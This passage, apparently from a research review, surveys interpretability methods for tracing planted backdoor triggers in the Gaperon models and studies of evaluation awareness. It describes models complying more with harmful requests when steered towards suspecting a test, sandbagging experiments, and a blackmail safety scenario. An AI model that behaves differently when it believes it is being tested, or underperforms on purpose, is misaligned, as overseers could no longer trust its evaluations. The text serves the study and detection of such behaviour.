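If the third run produces the payload, the copied activation was sufficient to restore it. In practice most components restore part of the effect, so researchers measure how much. For a trigger that switches a model from English to French, a suitable measure is the *logit difference* $L$. A logit is the raw score that a model gives a possible next token, and $L$ is the average logit of a set of French tokens minus the average logit of a set of English ones. The recovery is then

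$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{corrupted}}}{L_{\text{triggered}} - L_{\text{corrupted}}} \times 100\%$$

For example, suppose $L$ is 5.5 in the triggered run and −0.9 in the corrupted run, and copying one component into the corrupted run raises its $L$ to 3.1. This restores 4.0 of the 6.4 difference between the runs, so the recovery is 62.5 per cent.

Patching in the other direction tests for necessity. The researcher copies a corrupted activation into the triggered run and measures how much of the gap disappears. If $L$ fell from 5.5 to −0.6, about 95 per cent of the trigger's effect would be gone.

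A patch can reveal only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda use the example of a model completing "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from the same phrase in Italian shows where the model stores the language, and patching in activations from a sentence about the Louvre shows where it stores the landmark. To study a year trigger, a researcher could use two coding requests that differ only in their date, 2023 or 2024.

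Similar prompts also make the results easier to interpret. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026), Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues show that the two directions of patching give different results when a component's effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing. They ranked attention heads by importance in both directions. When the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.996. The correlation was 0.15 on a task with less similar prompts, in which GPT-2 medium had to name the person who receives something.

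Ordinary patching changes everything that comes after the patched component, so it cannot distinguish a direct connection from an indirect one. *Path patching* comes closest to testing a particular connection because it lets the changed activation reach only one chosen later component. For instance, a researcher could pass a different year only to the components that matter for writing code, while the rest of the model still uses the original year.

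### Attention heads that carry the trigger

Researchers at Inria, the French national institute for computer science, applied these methods to the Gaperon models in three studies published in 2026. The phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" makes the models continue English text in French, and "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum" makes them continue in German.

Lasnier and colleagues compared trigger heads with ordinary language heads using 1,000 English passages. They split each passage into an opening and a continuation, and translated both into four other languages. To find the heads that carry the trigger, they took each head's average activation on prompts with the real phrase and copied it into prompts with a fake Latin phrase of the same length. They measured how much more likely this made the first token of the French or German continuation. To find the ordinary language heads, they left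 out the Latin and compared openings in the target language with openings in English.

They measured the overlap between the two lists of ten heads with the *Jaccard index*, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, or three to six shared heads, across models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. The models also used many of the same heads to process Italian and Spanish, for which they have no trigger. Planting the triggers therefore did not create the shared heads, which are part of how the models handle languages in general.

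Part of the overlap follows from the method, because both comparisons score a head by how much it promotes the next word in the target language. A head that promotes French will therefore rank high however the switch to French began. The result is good evidence that the triggers produce their payload through ordinary language heads, but it provides little information about how the signal gets from the Latin phrase to those heads.

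Removing the shared heads made the models worse at predicting German continuations than removing random heads did, with and without the trigger. In the two larger models, it hardly affected predictions of French continuations, although patching had identified these heads as important for French too. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that the large amount of French in the training data gave the models redundant ways to produce it. If so, French resembles the first row of the table of thresholds, where removing one component makes no difference because another is enough.

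### A signal that language probes miss

In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues traced the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. The model splits the three Latin words into nine tokens. Reordering the words made little difference, except that completely reversing them lowered the trigger's success rate from 98.9 to 69.8 per cent. As a control, the researchers used randomly scrambled tokens instead of reordered words, and the model usually kept writing in English.

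To find where the model recognises the phrase, they copied the residual stream at its last token from the triggered run into the corrupted run, one layer at a time. Recovery rose between layers 3 and 7, where attention heads gather information from all nine tokens into the last position. No single head accounted for more than about 3 per cent of the effect, so removing one head at a time would have shown almost nothing. The ten strongest heads together accounted for 20 to 25 per cent.

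Kulumba and colleagues trained linear probes on 30 pairs of English and French sentences to tell the two languages apart. The probes identified ordinary French in every layer, but in the middle layers (17 to 26) they assigned triggered prompts almost no probability of being French. The trigger's effect still passed through those layers. When the researchers replaced the residual stream at the last token with its corrupted version at any one layer, the effect disappeared almost completely.

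The paper's abstract describes the hidden signal as orthogonal (at right angles) to the direction that separates French from English, but the researchers later express doubt about this. They computed a French-English direction from each of their 30 sentence pairs, and the directions agreed well only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the signal was best hidden, they found no stable direction for it to be orthogonal to. They therefore rely mainly on the patching experiments. Those experiments and the probe results support the claim that the model uses a signal that the language probes miss, but not the stronger claim that this signal is orthogonal to the French-English direction.

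The probes may also have failed because they learned to recognise the language of the text so far. A triggered prompt is English followed by three Latin words, so "not French" is the correct label for it, even if the model is about to continue in French. A probe trained to predict the language of the next word might have done better.

The replacement experiment can show that the signal passes through the last token's position, but not which feature carries it. It removes everything the model has stored there, including what the text is about, and the output was sometimes nonsense. In the final layers, it is also unsurprising that the signal passes through that position, since the model always computes the next token from it.

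The last layer's MLP, its feed-forward part, was mainly responsible for turning the signal into French. Restoring it alone recovered about 62 per cent of the trigger's effect. The next largest contribution, 22 per cent, came from the attention heads in layer 17, but it varied widely between prompts, and the researchers could not establish what those heads do.

Kulumba and colleagues also checked whether these figures depended on how they corrupted the prompts. They had replaced the trigger's tokens with random noise, which sometimes made the model produce repeated characters or fragments of code. Using common English words changed the figure for the last MLP by only about 3 percentage points. But in layer 3, copying the residual stream recovered 1 per cent of the effect with noise and 47 per cent with English words. A researcher who used only noise would have concluded that the last position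 held almost nothing useful in that layer.

### Features that detect and features that control

Replacing a whole residual stream is too crude to identify a feature, so *LLM Forensics* used SAEs to split the activations at the end of the trigger into separate features. The researchers scored each feature by how well it separated triggered prompts from control texts, using F1 (from 0 to 1). The controls included ordinary requests to translate into French or German, because otherwise a feature that is active whenever the model is about to write French would look like a trigger detector.

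The researchers then tested the ten highest-scoring features from each SAE. To test necessity, they removed all ten on 100 triggered prompts. To test sufficiency, they added the features one at a time, at four strengths, on 100 English prompts without the trigger. A language-identification program classified the continuations. The table gives results for six cases from layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model. The steering column shows the best result among the ten features.

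| Activations and language | F1 of best detector | Target language after steering | Triggered prompts before ablation | Triggered prompts after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, French | 1.000 | 1% | 97% | 100% |
| MLP, French | 1.000 | 1% | 100% | 98% |
| Residual stream, French (32,768 features) | 0.999 | 89% | 82% | 3% |
| Residual stream, French (131,072 features) | 0.998 | 4% | 89% | 28% |
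| Attention, German | 1.000 | 0% | 93% | 96% |
| Residual stream, German (32,768 features) | 0.999 | 0% | 92% | 0% |

Every SAE in the table contains a nearly perfect detector, so F1 can't be used to tell which ones also contain features that control the output. The attention features identify the French trigger without error, but adding them to a clean prompt almost never produces French, and removing them doesn't prevent it. In the smaller residual-stream SAE, removing the ten features reduced French from 82 to 3 per cent of outputs, and most of this effect came from a single feature. The model then continued in English on 89 per cent of the prompts, so the ablation had not simply left it unable to write.

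A feature can detect a trigger without controlling the payload if later layers don't use it, or if the model carries the same information elsewhere. The information is plausibly duplicated when the feature is in an attention or MLP output, because each output is only one contribution to the residual stream. The residual stream sums the contributions of all earlier layers, so removing a direction there leaves fewer other places for the information to be carried.

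Removing the residual-stream features stopped the German outputs completely, but adding them never started any, so the features were necessary for German output but not sufficient. The researchers attribute the failure to start German outputs to the training data, which was less than 1 per cent German. This might make German harder to start from an English prompt.

Another possible reason is that the best detector in this SAE was the same feature for both languages. Such a feature may indicate that one of the planted phrases is present, but not which one. It would then be necessary but not sufficient for the German payload. The two triggers shared some strong detectors in 13 of the 27 layers where they could be compared in the larger model, and in none of the 10 in the smallest model.

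Features in the last layer's residual stream were misleading in a different way. The best French detector there was active on 95 per cent of triggered prompts, but also on much other text, and it mostly promoted common French words. A gradient-based estimate, which approximates the effect of removing a feature, ranked it among the most influential on most prompts. Yet steering with it hardly ever produced French, and removing it along with the other candidates did not reduce the share of French outputs, which was 71 per cent before and 77 per cent after. Earlier layers had already determined that the output would be French, so the feature was probably a result of the switch to French rather than its cause.

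### SAEs trained without the trigger

About 1 per cent of the training examples for the SAEs in the table contained a trigger, roughly fifty times the share in the ordinary training mixture. A real investigator would not have this advantage. *LLM Forensics* also reports on SAEs trained on text with no triggers, which is closer to the position of someone who suspects a hidden rule but doesn't know the phrase.

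Layer 15 features from these SAEs could still control the language. One residual-stream feature switched clean prompts to French 91 per cent of the time, and another switched them to German 93 per cent of the time. Adding a single direction in layer 15 can therefore make the model start writing German, so the scarcity of German in the training data cannot fully explain why steering failed in the same layer with the other SAEs. Either those SAEs had not isolated a direction that worked, or the researchers did not include it among the ten features they tried.

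However, these features may not be part of the trigger's path, since any model that can write German presumably has some direction that makes it do so. The necessity test could have helped settle this, but it was unusable here because the SAEs reconstruct activations imperfectly. Passing the activations through them reduced the triggered outputs to 16 per cent French and 0 per cent German before the researchers removed any features.

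In layer 26, reconstruction did less damage. Removing residual-stream features there cut the French outputs from 75 to 39 per cent and the German ones from 92 to 39 per cent. Even SAEs trained without the trigger therefore contained features that its effect depended on. But the researchers used triggered prompts to rank the features and choose which to test, which an investigator who didn't know the phrase could not have done.

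### What each pattern of results supports

The Gaperon experiments include all four combinations of results. The example from the 1-billion-parameter model combines the best steering and ablation results from several SAEs for the same layer, so the two results may not come from the same SAE.

| Ablation stops the payload | Steering starts the payload | Example | What a tester can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
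| Yes | Yes | French, residual stream, layer 15 of the 8-billion model | The features very probably lie on a path to the payload |
| Yes | No | German, the same SAE | The payload depends on the features, which may need help from others |
| No | Yes | French, layer 8 of the 1-billion model | The features can cause the payload, but the trigger may use another route |
| No | No | French, attention, layer 15 of the 8-billion model | The tests found no connection for these features |

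Even two positive results apply only to the prompts and features tested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining patching with ablation, trying new families of prompts, and patching unrelated activations as a control. If patching those has the same effect, the original result shows only that the model is easy to disturb.

An ablation may fail to stop a payload because other components compensate. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this kind of compensation in GPT-2 small, on the task of naming the person who receives something. Three attention heads normally supply the name, but removing all three reduces the model's preference for the correct name over the wrong one by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads take over. Removing the backup heads along with the original three does 1.9 times as much damage as the heads' separate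 effects would suggest.

In the intact model, a completely dormant backup can look exactly like a component unrelated to the task. Gong and colleagues therefore first remove the main heads, then measure how much more each remaining head matters than before. This method ranked a documented backup head above an unrelated head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model. But it works only if the researcher already knows which heads are the main ones.

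*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) adds that compensation can mislead researchers about what the removed component did. Ablation is still useful, though. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backup components restored about 70 per cent of the lost effect. The remaining 30 per cent is usually large enough to detect if the researcher measures logits instead of only checking whether the final answer changed.

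Steering can fail for more reasons than ablation can. The feature may need a second condition that the prompt lacks. The researcher may add the feature in the wrong layer or at the wrong token, or add only part of the direction that the model uses. The two French residual-stream SAEs in the earlier table decompose the same activations from the same layer, but the best steering result was 89 per cent with the smaller SAE and 4 per cent with the larger. A tester who had only the larger one might have concluded that the French trigger had no controllable path in that layer.

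*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) recommends testing each feature at a range of steering strengths and in combination with other features. A model's response can change direction as the strength increases, and neighbouring features can compensate when a researcher changes only one.

The German trigger can be used to estimate how often a steering test misses a real connection. The connection certainly exists, because the Latin phrase turns more than 90 per cent of outputs into German. Yet when the researchers trained a separate SAE for each of 31 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model, steering with single features never produced German on more than 1 per cent of prompts. A negative result from a test that almost always misses a real connection is very weak evidence that no connection exists. A tester should therefore try the same procedure on a known trigger with a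 similar payload before drawing conclusions from a negative result.

A successful sufficiency test can be misleading too. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes an illusion that can arise when researchers patch along a single direction instead of a whole activation. The direction may be a mixture of two others. One differs between the two prompts, but no later component uses it. The other affects the output but normally has the same value on both prompts. Patching along the mixture uses the difference in the first direction to change the value along the second, so the output changes through a route that the model does not normally use.

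### Why an ordinary trigger may work differently

The Gaperon experiments show how detecting a trigger can be separate from controlling its payload. Because the triggers are rare strings and the payload is harmless, the experiments do not show how a model would connect an ordinary feature, such as the year, to harmful behaviour.

The path for a year trigger would probably begin differently. The trigger would need only a new connection from an existing feature, not a special detector like the one that assembles the nine Latin tokens.

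An ordinary feature would also make the necessity test harder to interpret. Removing a model's ability to recognise a meaningless Latin phrase does little other harm, but removing the year would also affect verb tenses, ages and the order of events. If the payload then stopped, the cause might be general disruption to the model rather than a broken connection. Changing 2024 to 2023 inside the model would do less damage than deleting the year, and path patching could limit the change to the components involved in the payload.

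The end of the path might also differ between a language switch and a harmful payload. A language switch is visible in the next few words, and a simple program can recognise it. A security flaw may depend on choices spread over many lines of code, so no single logit difference would capture it. *LLM Forensics* also notes that a harmful payload may draw on behaviour that safety training normally suppresses, whereas Gaperon models write French whenever it fits the text.

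Two experiments described earlier come closer to a year trigger, but neither traced a path from an unchanged, ordinary year feature to a harmful payload. Van Adrichem and colleagues studied a benign behaviour, verb tense, and Bricken and colleagues steered with a date feature that the harmful training had changed.

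## Whether recognising an evaluation changes what models do

Researchers have tested how the deployment setting is connected to behaviour more than they have for any other ordinary feature. They have a practical reason, since a model that behaves better whenever it recognises a test will look safer in tests than it is in use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test so often that the results would have been unreliable. In most of the experiments below, nobody had trained the models to misbehave, so the results also show how this feature is connected to behaviour in ordinary models.

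### Recognising a test and acting on it

Recognising an evaluation, mentioning it and acting on it are separate things in a language model, and measuring one can give a misleading picture of the others. Similarly, a student who notices that an exam is only a practice paper may mention it, put in less effort, do both or do neither.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports figures from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, on two of Anthropic's models. When the institute asked after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation, Claude Opus 4.5 identified evaluations 12.5 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 identified them 45.5 per cent of the time. But the share of interactions in which the model raised the possibility unprompted fell from 11.0 to 2.3 per cent. Counting only the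 unprompted mentions would have suggested that the newer model recognised fewer evaluations.

Heidari and colleagues compared, prompt by prompt, whether models recognised a test and whether they mentioned it, using six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they presented the other party as a real user or an evaluator. At its best layer, the probe separated benchmark prompts from real users' messages with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. The researchers then gave the models 1,000 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that tests honesty under pressure. Another AI model scored each response from 0 to 3 for how clearly it showed awareness of a test. At least 93.9 per cent of each model's responses scored 0.

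The probe's scores hardly predicted these judgements. The correlation was below 0.19 in every model and layer, and a random direction predicted them better in four of the six models. This is partly because all the prompts came from a benchmark and nearly all the responses had the same score, which left little variation to predict. Still, the probe could not identify the few prompts on which a model would mention a test.

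Being better at recognising evaluations also doesn't mean that a model changes its behaviour more. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured how well up to 37 open models sorted transcripts into evaluation and deployment, and how much different framings changed their responses to harmful requests. Models that sorted the transcripts better tended to change their responses less, the opposite of what we would expect if models adapted to the tests they recognised. The correlation was −0.79 and remained after controlling for model size. It doesn't show that recognition makes models more consistent, because more thorough training might make them both better at sorting and more consistent in refusing.

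Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests from HarmBench, and the models complied with 18.0 per cent on average. Adding that the situation was real reduced this to 12.2 per cent, and adding that a grader would assess the response reduced it to 13.2 per cent. If models simply behaved better in tests, saying the situation was real should have raised compliance. Perhaps both statements made the request seem more serious. Calling a request hypothetical raised compliance in some models, including by 30.1 percentage points in Qwen2-7B.

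### Steering three reasoning models

Changing the prompt also changes what the model reads, so it can't isolate the effect of recognition. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) kept the prompt fixed and changed the model instead. It studied QwQ-32B, Qwen3-32B and a version of Qwen trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. All three are reasoning models, which write out a long passage of reasoning before they answer.

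Abdelnabi and Salem started with 2,587 pairs of harmful requests, in which one request contained a plausible name or web address and the other an obviously invented one. An AI judge marked passages of the models' reasoning that mentioned a possible test, such as "the user might be testing my compliance". Abdelnabi and Salem averaged the activations over each passage and trained a linear probe to distinguish these passages from ones that dealt only with the task. The probe was 92.7 to 95.4 per cent accurate.

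By then the model had already written down its suspicion, so the probe could partly have been detecting text about testing. In QwQ-32B, accuracy was only about 71 per cent when the researchers used the activation at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The direction they steered with may therefore be more closely related to stating a suspicion than to recognising a test without saying so.

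To steer the models, they edited the weights instead of the activations. They found the 800 rows of feed-forward weights most closely aligned with the probe's direction $m$, and changed each row $w$ by a multiple of it:

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha m$$

A positive $\alpha$ should make the model more likely to treat a prompt as a test, and a negative one less likely. The edits changed the models' reasoning as intended. On requests kept out of training, 17.7 per cent of QwQ-32B's responses showed signs of treating them as possible tests. This rose to 57.9 per cent with a positive edit and fell to 0.8 per cent with a negative one.

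Abdelnabi and Salem measured harmful behaviour with 150 further pairs of requests, such as requests to forge an academic transcript from Stanford University and from "Test University". The model could comply by calling a document-writing tool, so a simple program could check whether it had done so. The table shows the percentage of requests on which each model complied.

| Model | Name in the request | Steered away from awareness | Unmodified | Steered towards awareness |
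|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Real | 28.8 | 36.2 | 56.3 |
| QwQ-32B | Invented | 53.0 | 69.7 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | Real | 41.8 | 20.1 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | Invented | 68.0 | 37.5 | 42.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 version | Real | 9.4 | 12.0 | 27.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 version | Invented | 15.4 | 20.8 | 40.2 |

QwQ-32B and the DeepSeek-R1 version complied more, and so became more harmful, when they were more inclined to suspect a test. A model that hides its bad behaviour from testers would do the opposite. In Qwen3-32B, reducing awareness of being tested doubled compliance with the requests that used real names. Abdelnabi and Salem suggest that the unmodified model had complied less because it suspected a test.

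But increasing awareness also raised Qwen3-32B's compliance slightly. If suspicion made the model less compliant, more suspicion should have lowered compliance. One possible explanation is that the edits also damaged the model's ability to refuse. The researchers used values of $\alpha$ up to 0.07 to increase awareness and down to −0.35 to reduce it, so the largest edits that reduced awareness were five times the size of the largest that increased it. Testing equally large edits in random directions would help to check this explanation, but the reported rates cover only the steered models and unmodified ones.

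The effect also depended on the kind of task. Abdelnabi and Salem saw no significant change in compliance on HarmBench or on their original requests, where the models wrote long answers and an AI judge decided whether they had complied. They suggest the judge may have missed partial compliance. The models may also treat using a tool differently from writing text.

### Steering other open models

Nayan and colleagues computed the difference between a model's average activations in evaluation and deployment contexts, and added it to layers 4, 9 and 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the same time. Steering towards evaluation raised the model's rate of compliance with 200 harmful requests from HarmBench by 7.5 percentage points, and steering towards deployment lowered it by the same amount. As a control, they added a random vector of the same size, which lowered compliance by 2.5 points.

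This is fairly good evidence of a connection in one model, although 7.5 points is only 15 requests. The steering did little general damage, with accuracy on school mathematics problems falling from 84.8 to 81.8 per cent. The effect was also in the same direction as in QwQ-32B, where a stronger evaluation signal led to more compliance.

The random controls were less reassuring on another task, in which the model sorted transcripts into evaluation and deployment. Steering towards evaluation reduced the AUROC of its answers from 0.676 to 0.552, because the model began to call nearly everything an evaluation. A random vector had no such effect. But steering away from evaluation lowered the AUROC to 0.601 with the learned vector and to 0.608 with the random one. The evidence that the learned direction has a special effect is therefore stronger for steering towards evaluation than for steering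 away from it.

In three other models, steering one layer at a time changed the AUROC on this sorting task by at most 0.017. Nayan and colleagues conclude that a noticeable effect requires changing several layers.

Heidari and colleagues did get results by steering single layers, but they measured what models said, not whether they did anything harmful. They steered four models with the direction from their 16 prompt pairs. At the best layer and strength, steering towards evaluation raised the average awareness score by about 1.5 points out of 3 in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. Qwen3-32B responded irregularly and sometimes produced nothing. Steering the other way could not reduce the scores much because they were already close to zero.

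Steering along a direction can therefore make a model mention tests, even though the direction's value on ordinary prompts doesn't predict when the model will mention one. Heidari and colleagues also found that before the Olmo3 models had any training as assistants, they already separated evaluation from deployment, and steering changed what they wrote. This suggests that the feature and its connection to talk of testing come at least partly from ordinary text.

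### Experiments that found little or no effect

An independent researcher tested whether the evaluation feature causes sandbagging in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researcher fitted a direction to prompts whose purpose and format varied independently, as Devbunova's did. This direction separated evaluation from deployment with an AUROC of about 0.81 on new framings, compared with about 0.64 for baselines such as prompt length and random directions.

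The researcher then prompted the model to sandbag on 300 multiple-choice questions and steered it at nine strengths. Success criteria set in advance included a change in accuracy of at least 5 percentage points and a larger effect than 24 random directions of the same size. At layer 12, where the direction worked well on new framings, accuracy changed by only −1.77 points between the two extreme strengths, which was indistinguishable from the effect of the random directions.

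Steering at layer 24 changed accuracy by 11.3 points, but the change was in the wrong direction, and steering along random directions had effects just as large. Without the random directions for comparison, the size of the change could have looked like evidence of a strong connection.

The result doesn't rule out a connection. The researcher describes the steering as gentle, because even the strongest setting barely changed the model's output on harmless prompts, and plans to repeat the test with stronger steering. The researcher also tested the three layers separately, and Nayan and colleagues found single-layer steering weak in other models. Finally, the model sandbagged because its prompt led it to, which it could do without using its evaluation feature. The result may therefore not tell us much about a model that underperforms because it has recognised a test.

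Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026), whose study Donnelly and colleagues cite, changed what models wrote about being in a test instead of changing their activations. They tested eight open reasoning models on 500 items each for safety, alignment, moral dilemmas and political opinions. In one experiment, they inserted a sentence expressing suspicion of a test about a third of the way through the model's reasoning, then let the model continue. The control was a sentence of reflection that didn't mention testing. In another experiment, they cut the reasoning off before the first mention of a test and resampled until the model finished without mentioning one.

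They measured the change in the models' answers with Cohen's omega, on which 0.1 is conventionally a small effect and 0.3 a medium one. Inserting the sentence had an effect of at most 0.06, and removing mentions at most 0.12. Inserting the sentence at the start of the reasoning had a larger effect, moving political answers 11.3 percentage points towards neutrality. Models may therefore settle on an answer early and mention the test afterwards, when doing so no longer affects what they do.

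These averages cover all eight models, and some models changed more. Qwen3-32B accounted for most of the effect on safety, and it was also the model whose compliance doubled when Abdelnabi and Salem reduced its awareness. Most of the models seldom gave unsafe answers, so suspecting a test could not make them much safer. The models may also have still recognised the test after the mentions were removed. They often mentioned it again, and many attempts reached the limit of 20 resamples without producing reasoning that didn't mention it.

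Other researchers have found larger effects. Donnelly and colleagues cite two studies. Schoen and colleagues (2025) inserted or removed reasoning about evaluation, which changed how often models took covert actions. Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on information about how evaluations work may behave more safely even if they never mention being evaluated. The effect of recognition seems to vary with the model and the behaviour.

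### A model trained to mark the tests it recognises

Methods for detecting unspoken recognition are hard to judge without knowing which prompts a model has recognised as tests. Asking the model changes the prompt, and knowing that a prompt came from a benchmark is not enough, because the model may treat it as an ordinary request. Donnelly and colleagues tried to solve this problem by training Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, without mentioning the evaluation in its reasoning.

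This is a harmless conditional disposition. Its trigger is an ordinary circumstance that the model has to infer, unlike the Latin phrases that serve as triggers in the Gaperon models.

The training had two stages. In the first, the model read 164,470 invented documents about a company called Guild AI, whose X100 models add the sign when they believe they are being evaluated. The model learned the rule, but it also reasoned at length about whether to apply it. In the second stage, the researchers used another AI model to edit that discussion out of the reasoning. They then used supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation to train the model to prefer the edited versions.

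The table shows the percentage of answers with the sign when the system prompt identified the model as an X100. MMLU is a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, EvalAwareBench was built to study evaluation awareness, and WildChat contains real conversations with ChatGPT. The last two columns show the effect of steering with the direction from the 16 prompt pairs that Heidari and colleagues used.

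| Prompts | X100 prompt only | Told it is an evaluation | Told it is not an evaluation | Steered towards evaluation | Steered towards deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 99.7 | 99.9 | 0.1 | 99.9 | 90.6 |
| HarmBench | 5.0 | 94.3 | 0.0 | 40.8 | 0.2 |
| EvalAwareBench | 11.7 | 70.8 | 0.3 | 56.4 | 0.2 |
| WildChat | 14.8 | 62.1 | 0.2 | 37.5 | 0.9 |

The sign depends on more than format. The same MMLU questions nearly always produced it with the X100 prompt alone, but almost never did when the system prompt also said that the interaction was not an evaluation. The steering results show that an evaluation direction affects the sign, as one would expect after this training. Hua and colleagues, whom Donnelly and colleagues cite, found a similar result in an earlier model. They trained it to add type hints (notes on what kind of data a program handles) to its code only in evaluations,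 and steering it towards deployment made it add them less often.

Without a hint in the system prompt, though, the sign mainly tracks whether the model recognises an exam question, and is a poor label for recognising a safety test. Donnelly and colleagues compared it with what the original Qwen model said about the same prompts. The sign appeared more often on prompts that the original model described as test questions (a rank correlation of 0.42), but slightly less often on those where that model suspected that the user was testing it (−0.09). The sign was therefore rare on HarmBench, although the original model voiced such a suspicion on 14 per cent of those prompts.

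### Predicting the mark from activations

Donnelly and colleagues used the sign to test three kinds of detector, which read the model's activations from before the sign appeared. Ten detectors were linear probes. Another 22 used the Jacobian Lens, which translates an activation into likely words by replacing the later layers with an average linear approximation of their effect. They measured how strongly these words concerned evaluation or deployment. For the third kind, they asked an activation oracle whether the model believed it was in evaluation or deployment. They built all the detectors on the original Qwen model, so none could have learned what the sign meant.

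The detectors worked best just before the model started reasoning. The table gives the AUROC of the best detector of each kind at that point, again with the X100 prompt. BBH is a collection of reasoning problems, and Triggers is the set of harmful requests that Abdelnabi and Salem created.

| Prompts | Best linear probe | Best Jacobian Lens score | Best activation oracle score |
|---|---|---|---|
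| WildChat | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

None of the detectors worked on all four sets, and on Triggers none was clearly better than chance. Even these figures overstate the detectors' performance, because the researchers selected the best of many versions after seeing the results. When they chose the best version of the same question for the original Qwen model, which lacked the oracle's special training, its median was 0.580, so the training added little. The BBH results are also doubtful because those prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and the first word alone predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.973.

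Donnelly and colleagues regard this as an easy test, because the model relies on conspicuous cues and signals its recognition openly. But it was also hard, because the detectors had to work on a model that training had changed, and they targeted a general idea of evaluation while the model's signal mostly followed exam questions. The failures may therefore reflect a mismatch between the detectors and the label as well as weak detectors.

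The direction that worked best for steering was poor at detecting when the sign would occur. At the point where the other detectors did best, its median AUROC was 0.485, slightly worse than guessing, yet adding it to six layers raised the rate of the sign on HarmBench from 5.0 to 40.8 per cent. This is the reverse of the result in the Gaperon models, where some features detected the trigger perfectly without controlling the payload. Perhaps prompts vary along this direction for many unrelated reasons, which hide the small part due to recognising a test, while steering pushes the model far enough to have an effect anyway. A tester who discarded every direction with a low detection score would have missed this effect.

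### Anthropic's evidence of unspoken recognition

Researchers at Anthropic are more optimistic. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, conclude that their method can identify evaluation awareness that a model doesn't voice. The method uses two language models. The first turns an activation $h$ into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. They train together to reduce the error

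$$\|h - \text{Rebuild}(\text{Describe}(h))\|^2$$

If the second model succeeds, the description must have carried much of the information in the activation. The finished versions account for 60 to 80 per cent of the variance.

One of Anthropic's safety tests gives Claude a chance to blackmail an engineer who is about to replace it. Claude Opus 4.6 declined and did not mention a test in its reasoning, but descriptions of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

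Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they can't check such a description against what the model really believed, so they tested whether the measure changed when it should. They compared evaluations with real use, steered the model's evaluation awareness and edited test scenarios to make them more realistic. Each time, the measured awareness changed as they expected, even in transcripts where the model said almost nothing about being evaluated.

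For each transcript, they obtained descriptions at 50 random tokens in Claude's responses, and counted the transcript as aware if a grading model found awareness in any of them. If the grader wrongly flagged 1 per cent of descriptions, and the mistakes were independent, this rule would flag 39 per cent of transcripts that showed no awareness. In practice, it flagged 2 in 50 real programming sessions, both about designing evaluations, so false alarms seem to be rare in such sessions.

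The results don't directly contradict those of Donnelly and colleagues, who did not test this method and asked a different question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed that measured awareness is higher on average in groups of transcripts where one would expect more of it. Donnelly and colleagues asked whether a detector could pick out the individual prompts that a model had recognised as evaluations. A measure can be higher on average in one group than in another and still fail to identify individual prompts.

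Another weakness is that a copy of Claude writes the descriptions, and an activation contains a lot of information about the prompt. The copy might therefore infer that the prompt looks like a test even if the original model had not. Making a scenario more realistic would then reduce the measured awareness whether or not the original model had recognised anything. The descriptions also contain many false details about the text, although their general themes are more reliable. A model that marks recognised tests would be a useful check on the method, even though the label is imperfect.

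Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether a related representation affects behaviour. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a formula in the system prompt that rewarded even ones. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the formula, it always gave an odd number. They then took the descriptions of an activation at the end of the formula, changed "reward" to "penalty", rebuilt activations from the original and edited descriptions, and steered the model with the difference. This made Claude give odd numbers more often, and had a larger effect than steering with a random vector. This is evidence that Claude's representation of how its answer would be scored affected the answer. They add that Claude's behaviour on this prompt is brittle.

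### Connections that exist for harmless reasons

In several of these models, changing an evaluation feature changes how often the model complies with harmful requests, so the feature has a downstream connection to harmful behaviour. An ordinary model can also have such a connection, which the argument treats as the sign of a harmful disposition.

A model that forges a transcript from "Test University" because the university is invented may be following a sensible rule of refusing requests that would hurt someone and helping with exercises that wouldn't. The transcript can't deceive an employer. Abdelnabi and Salem raise this possibility, suggesting that a model aware of a test may ignore consequences. One model noted in its reasoning that the request concerned a fake blog, "so it's safe to create it in the scenario". If models follow this rule, strengthening the evaluation feature would raise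 compliance, as it did in QwQ-32B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

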